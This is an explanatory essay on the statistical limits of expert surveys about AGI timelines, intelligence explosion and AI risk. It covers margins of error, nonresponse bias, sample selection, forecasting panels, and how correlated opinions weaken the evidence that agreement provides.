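Better questions wouldn't help much if the wrong people answered them or if nobody knew the answers. The surveys are strong evidence that certain opinions exist among AI researchers, weaker evidence of how common those opinions are, and even weaker evidence that they are right. Readers can estimate the size of some possible errors, and the largest of these doesn't shrink as a survey grows.

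### Small samples

The 3.9% of researchers who told Cybernews that AGI can't be achieved were four people out of 103. If Cybernews had happened to reach a different 103 researchers from the same population, it might easily have found two such people, or seven. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of people in it. Here that gives a range from 0.2% to 7.6%. The lower end can't be right, because if only 0.2% of researchers held this view, a sample of 103 would almost never include four of them. The formula works badly for small counts because it calculates the margin from the observed share, which is itself unreliable. A better method, the Wilson interval, tries every possible true share and keeps those that would make four out of 103 unsurprising. It runs from 1.5% to 9.6%.

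So the true share could be less than half or more than twice the published figure. If Cybernews had surveyed 1,030 people and 40 had given this answer, the interval would be 2.9% to 5.2%. Both methods assume a random sample of the population, but the people in this sample chose to answer.

### People who don't reply

Suppose that 10% of the people invited to a survey reply, and 90% of those agree with some claim. Ten percent is roughly the response rate behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the report on the December 2024 round. The people who said they agree make up 9% of everyone invited. If nobody else agrees, the true share is 9%, and if everybody else does, it is 99%. In general, if a fraction *r* of the people invited reply and a fraction *a* of those agree, the share among everyone invited lies between

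*ra* and *ra* + (1 − *r*)

The width of this range is 1 − *r*, so inviting ten times as many people doesn't narrow it unless a larger fraction of them reply. In Etzioni's poll, 20 of the 80 fellows who replied said superintelligence would "never" arrive, and 113 didn't reply. Among all 193 fellows, the share who would have said "never" could be anywhere from 10% to 69%.

The extremes are very unlikely, since they require everyone who didn't reply to hold the same opinion. More realistically, people with one opinion might have been somewhat more willing to reply than others. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be right. If such people were twice as willing to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 17%. If they were half as willing, it would be 45%, which is still a minority.

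Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't, to see who was missing. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Grace and colleagues describe most groups as responding at similar rates, which seems a little generous. But these differences probably had a modest effect on the forecast dates. Women made up only about a tenth of either group, and heavily cited authors gave much the same forecasts for HLMI as everyone else. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did, so the combined date would probably have been slightly earlier if more people in Asia had replied.

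These checks can't detect people who decline because of their opinions. For example, a professor who likes thinking about the far future might fill in the survey, while one who considers such questions silly ignores it. If both have the same age, country and number of citations, the checks would find no difference between them. Grace and colleagues also checked whether these characteristics were linked to beliefs about when HLMI would arrive and how well it would turn out, but they don't describe a similar check for beliefs about an intelligence explosion.

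AI Impacts acknowledges that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part in the survey. A "tiny informal poll" also suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might be avoiding it because of their views, though AI Impacts doubts the figure is that high. Even a figure of 10% would change the results little. If all those people rejected the explosion argument and the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, the true share who found it likely would be about 27% instead of 29%.

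AI Impacts also separately analyzed the answers of people who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because of strong feelings about AI, yet their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the result wasn't due to a few enthusiasts. The 2023 data are public, so anyone could run the same check on the answers about the intelligence explosion argument.

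### Who gets an invitation?

The organizers of a survey also decide which communities hear about it. The Delphi study by the University of Queensland and MIT, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), required participants to have at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or at least three substantive research contributions in areas such as AI governance. A professor who designs neural networks and has never worked on risk or governance might not qualify, though AI Impacts would invite the same professor to its survey. Journalists call both groups "AI experts" in headlines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a 20% response rate (163 of 826 people) for the channels where the organizers could count invitations. The study had 272 participants, so about 109 apparently came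 through other channels, and nobody knows how many people there saw the invitation and ignored it.

Social networks affect small samples most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) This study is separate from the 25 interviews on automating AI research. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS. Others were PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and participants in the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship.

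Field asked how far people agreed with various statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

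The whole sample's average response to the first statement, which concerns present methods, was 2.54, on the side of disagreement. If half the sample had been safety researchers and half academics, the average would have been about 3, which is neutral. So the average can shift from disagreement to neutrality just because the organizer knows different people.

The averages for safety researchers also seem to come from only seven people. Each is a whole number divided by seven (3.57 is 25/7, for example), and safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents whose jobs Field reports. Seven people, most of them from one fellowship, can't represent the profession. The industry group was also small and covered companies of all kinds, so its doubts about present methods don't contradict the confidence that interviewers found at frontier AI companies.

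### Does knowing more change people's opinions?

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, but the detailed results imply that at least 37% had.)

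Respondents who knew AI safety ideas such as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence were more worried. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Only 23% of respondents were familiar with the idea, so that 15% is probably three or four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion.

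Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry could come first. The survey included a small test of whether reading changes opinions. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no statistically significant effect. The result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them. It doesn't rule out that knowledge changes minds, though, because a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of study.

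How familiar experts seem with AI safety also depends on the terms a survey uses. The machine learning researchers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) rated themselves moderately familiar with it on average, but that survey described safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who makes image classifiers more robust could truthfully claim to know a lot about safety in that survey and still score close to zero in Field's.

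The same difficulty would affect any link between knowing the case for an intelligence explosion and believing it. People who have read Good and Chalmers may be convinced because the arguments are strong, or they may have read the arguments because they already found the idea plausible.

### Forecasts that have come due

Another way to judge experts is to check their earlier forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel in June 2025 partly for this purpose. The panel includes 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, such as computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and AI policy specialists. Most of the institute's questions will have a clear answer by a stated date.

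Some early results suggest the experts are too cautious. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on one coding benchmark would be 14% in 2026, and AI has already reached 33%. The two figures may not refer to exactly the same problems, so a difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap. But the institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

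Experts may also have predicted some AI advances too early. AI Impacts asked researchers about 18 specific tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues report that the predicted dates moved later for 15 of them. This is evidence against the claim that experts always underestimate AI, though the 2023 predictions may be the mistaken ones.

In the spring of 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80%. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. She would also have to think human-level intelligence is probably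 computable, unless she expected the panelists to be wrong that AGI exists.

If the panel generally underestimates progress, its estimate of 2050 is probably too late. But a wrong benchmark forecast is much weaker evidence about the two claims, because predicting next year's scores requires different knowledge. Someone could forecast every benchmark perfectly by extending the recent trend and still have no idea whether progress would accelerate once AI did nearly all the research. Waiting also can't prove the skeptics about computability right, because even if human-level AI still doesn't exist in 2100, a believer can reasonably reply that it will take longer.

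### How a 23% vote share became a probability

Even a careful survey can end up with a misleading headline, as happened with the same panel. The institute first reported 23% as the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but that figure was the predicted share of the panel that would pick the rapid scenario, out of three, as closest to reality.

Critics of the report compared this to an election. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In the same way, an expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario could mean any of these:

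- She is certain the panel will divide, with 23% choosing the rapid scenario and most of the rest choosing the moderate one. Her probability that the rapid scenario wins the vote is zero.
- She thinks the evidence will be so clear that everyone will agree, and she gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance of being the unanimous choice. Only in this case is 23% also her probability.
- She expects a close three-way vote, which the rapid scenario would win with barely more than a third. Her probability that it wins could then be almost 70%, since 70% of one third is about 23%.

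The published number is therefore consistent with almost any belief from "impossible" to "more likely than not". The wording "closest to reality" also makes the number harder to interpret, because a panelist might choose the rapid scenario in 2030 even if only some of its predictions had come true.

Before the institute corrected its report in November 2025, a member of the panel had also misdescribed the question in an online discussion, and had taken the mistake as a sign that the question was too confusing to be useful. Still, the format has an advantage, because "rapid progress" is too vague to measure directly, and asking what colleagues will say in 2030 gives the forecast something definite to be checked against. But forecasters then have to predict opinion as well as AI.

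### Should anyone defer to AI researchers?

Even a perfect survey would show only what AI researchers think. Whether others should adopt those views depends on how much the researchers know about the particular question.

The simplest reason to defer to AI researchers is that they know the technology better than anyone else. Grace and colleagues don't regard their respondents as accurate forecasters, but still consider them among the people best placed to make informed guesses. AI Impacts adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on an assumption about how it will develop. Many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

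Surveys can also refute claims about what experts believe, even when they can't settle what is true. AI Impacts notes that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. The 2023 answers similarly contradict any claim that no serious researcher expects an intelligence explosion, since about 87 of the 299 people who rated the argument found it likely or quite likely to be right. That group could be a smaller share of the whole field than of those who replied, but it would still exist.

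Political leaders have sometimes deferred to the experts without noticing that they disagree. In 2023, Hinton and many other researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited warnings from "scientists and experts" when he proposed international measures on AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented one side of a deep division as the shared view of the whole community. They also argue that this division isn't mainly about technology. In their account, people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree on three largely non-technical questions:

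- Can intelligence exist outside biology?
- How far into the future can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- What shape does technological progress take over the long run?

The question about biology is close to the question of computability, and the question about the shape of progress bears directly on an intelligence explosion. Fisher and Severini add that AGI is still hypothetical, so detailed knowledge of today's systems can't establish what it will be like. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

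Extrapolating progress was popular long before computers, and it has gone badly wrong. The historian Henry Adams generalized from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration", which he extended to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modern arguments for an intelligence explosion are more careful because they describe a mechanism rather than just extending a curve. But they still rely on assumptions about growth that machine learning training doesn't teach people to judge.

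Fisher and Severini conclude that debates about the future of AI need a broader idea of expertise. Their argument is persuasive for computability but less so for an intelligence explosion, which depends partly on technical facts, such as whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Economists can work out what follows from the answer, but researchers at AI companies are most likely to know it.

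| Question | Most relevant knowledge | What AI researchers can add |
|---|---|---|
| Is human-level intelligence computable? | Logic, physics and cognitive science | Examples of abilities that programs already have |
| Will present methods reach AGI? | Machine learning | Most of the evidence |
| Would automated research cause an explosion? | Economics and machine learning | First-hand knowledge of what slows research down |
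| Does superintelligence need an explosion? | All of these, and a clear idea of what "need" means | Knowledge of other possible routes |

Readers therefore have the most reason to defer to AI researchers about present methods and the least about computability. On computability, it is better to examine the arguments than to count how many people accept them.

The choice of experts may matter less than the table suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every question that clearly concerned AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But most of those questions were about what AI will do and how widely people will use it. Economists and computer scientists could agree about the use of AI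 at work in 2030 and still disagree about whether automated research would keep accelerating itself.

### Agreement and copying

Economists and computer scientists may give the same forecasts because they reached them separately from different evidence, or because they all read the same news. Shared influences make agreement weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, as they do in a Delphi survey.

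Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and that an expert is twice as likely to accept it if it's true as if it's false. Five experts in a survey accept it. If each worked it out alone, each answer doubles the odds, which become 32 to 1, or about 97%. If one worked it out and the other four copied, the survey result would be the same, but the odds would be only 2 to 1, or about 67%.

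Large surveys have a milder version of this problem, because researchers share textbooks, conferences and famous colleagues even when they answer alone. Suppose that each forecast is equally prone to error, and that the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey are worth about ten independent forecasters. So are the 2,778 in the survey before it, and the 103 people who answered Cybernews are worth about nine. The larger surveys still measure opinion in the field much more precisely. They just don't bring readers much closer to the truth once the researchers' shared mistakes outweigh their individual ones.

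Copying colleagues' views may be a particular problem with computability, because many people who work in AI may assume that intelligence is computable without having examined the question. If so, the agreement of a thousand researchers adds little evidence beyond the arguments that persuaded the founders of the field. Agreement among a physicist, a neuroscientist and a logician who had each looked for a reason to reject the idea and found none might be better evidence. Survey researchers could explore this by asking people how they reached their answer and whether they would keep it if their colleagues disagreed.

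Researchers seem to feel more independent about dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". So more than half didn't think they were just following other researchers, though people don't always notice when they are.
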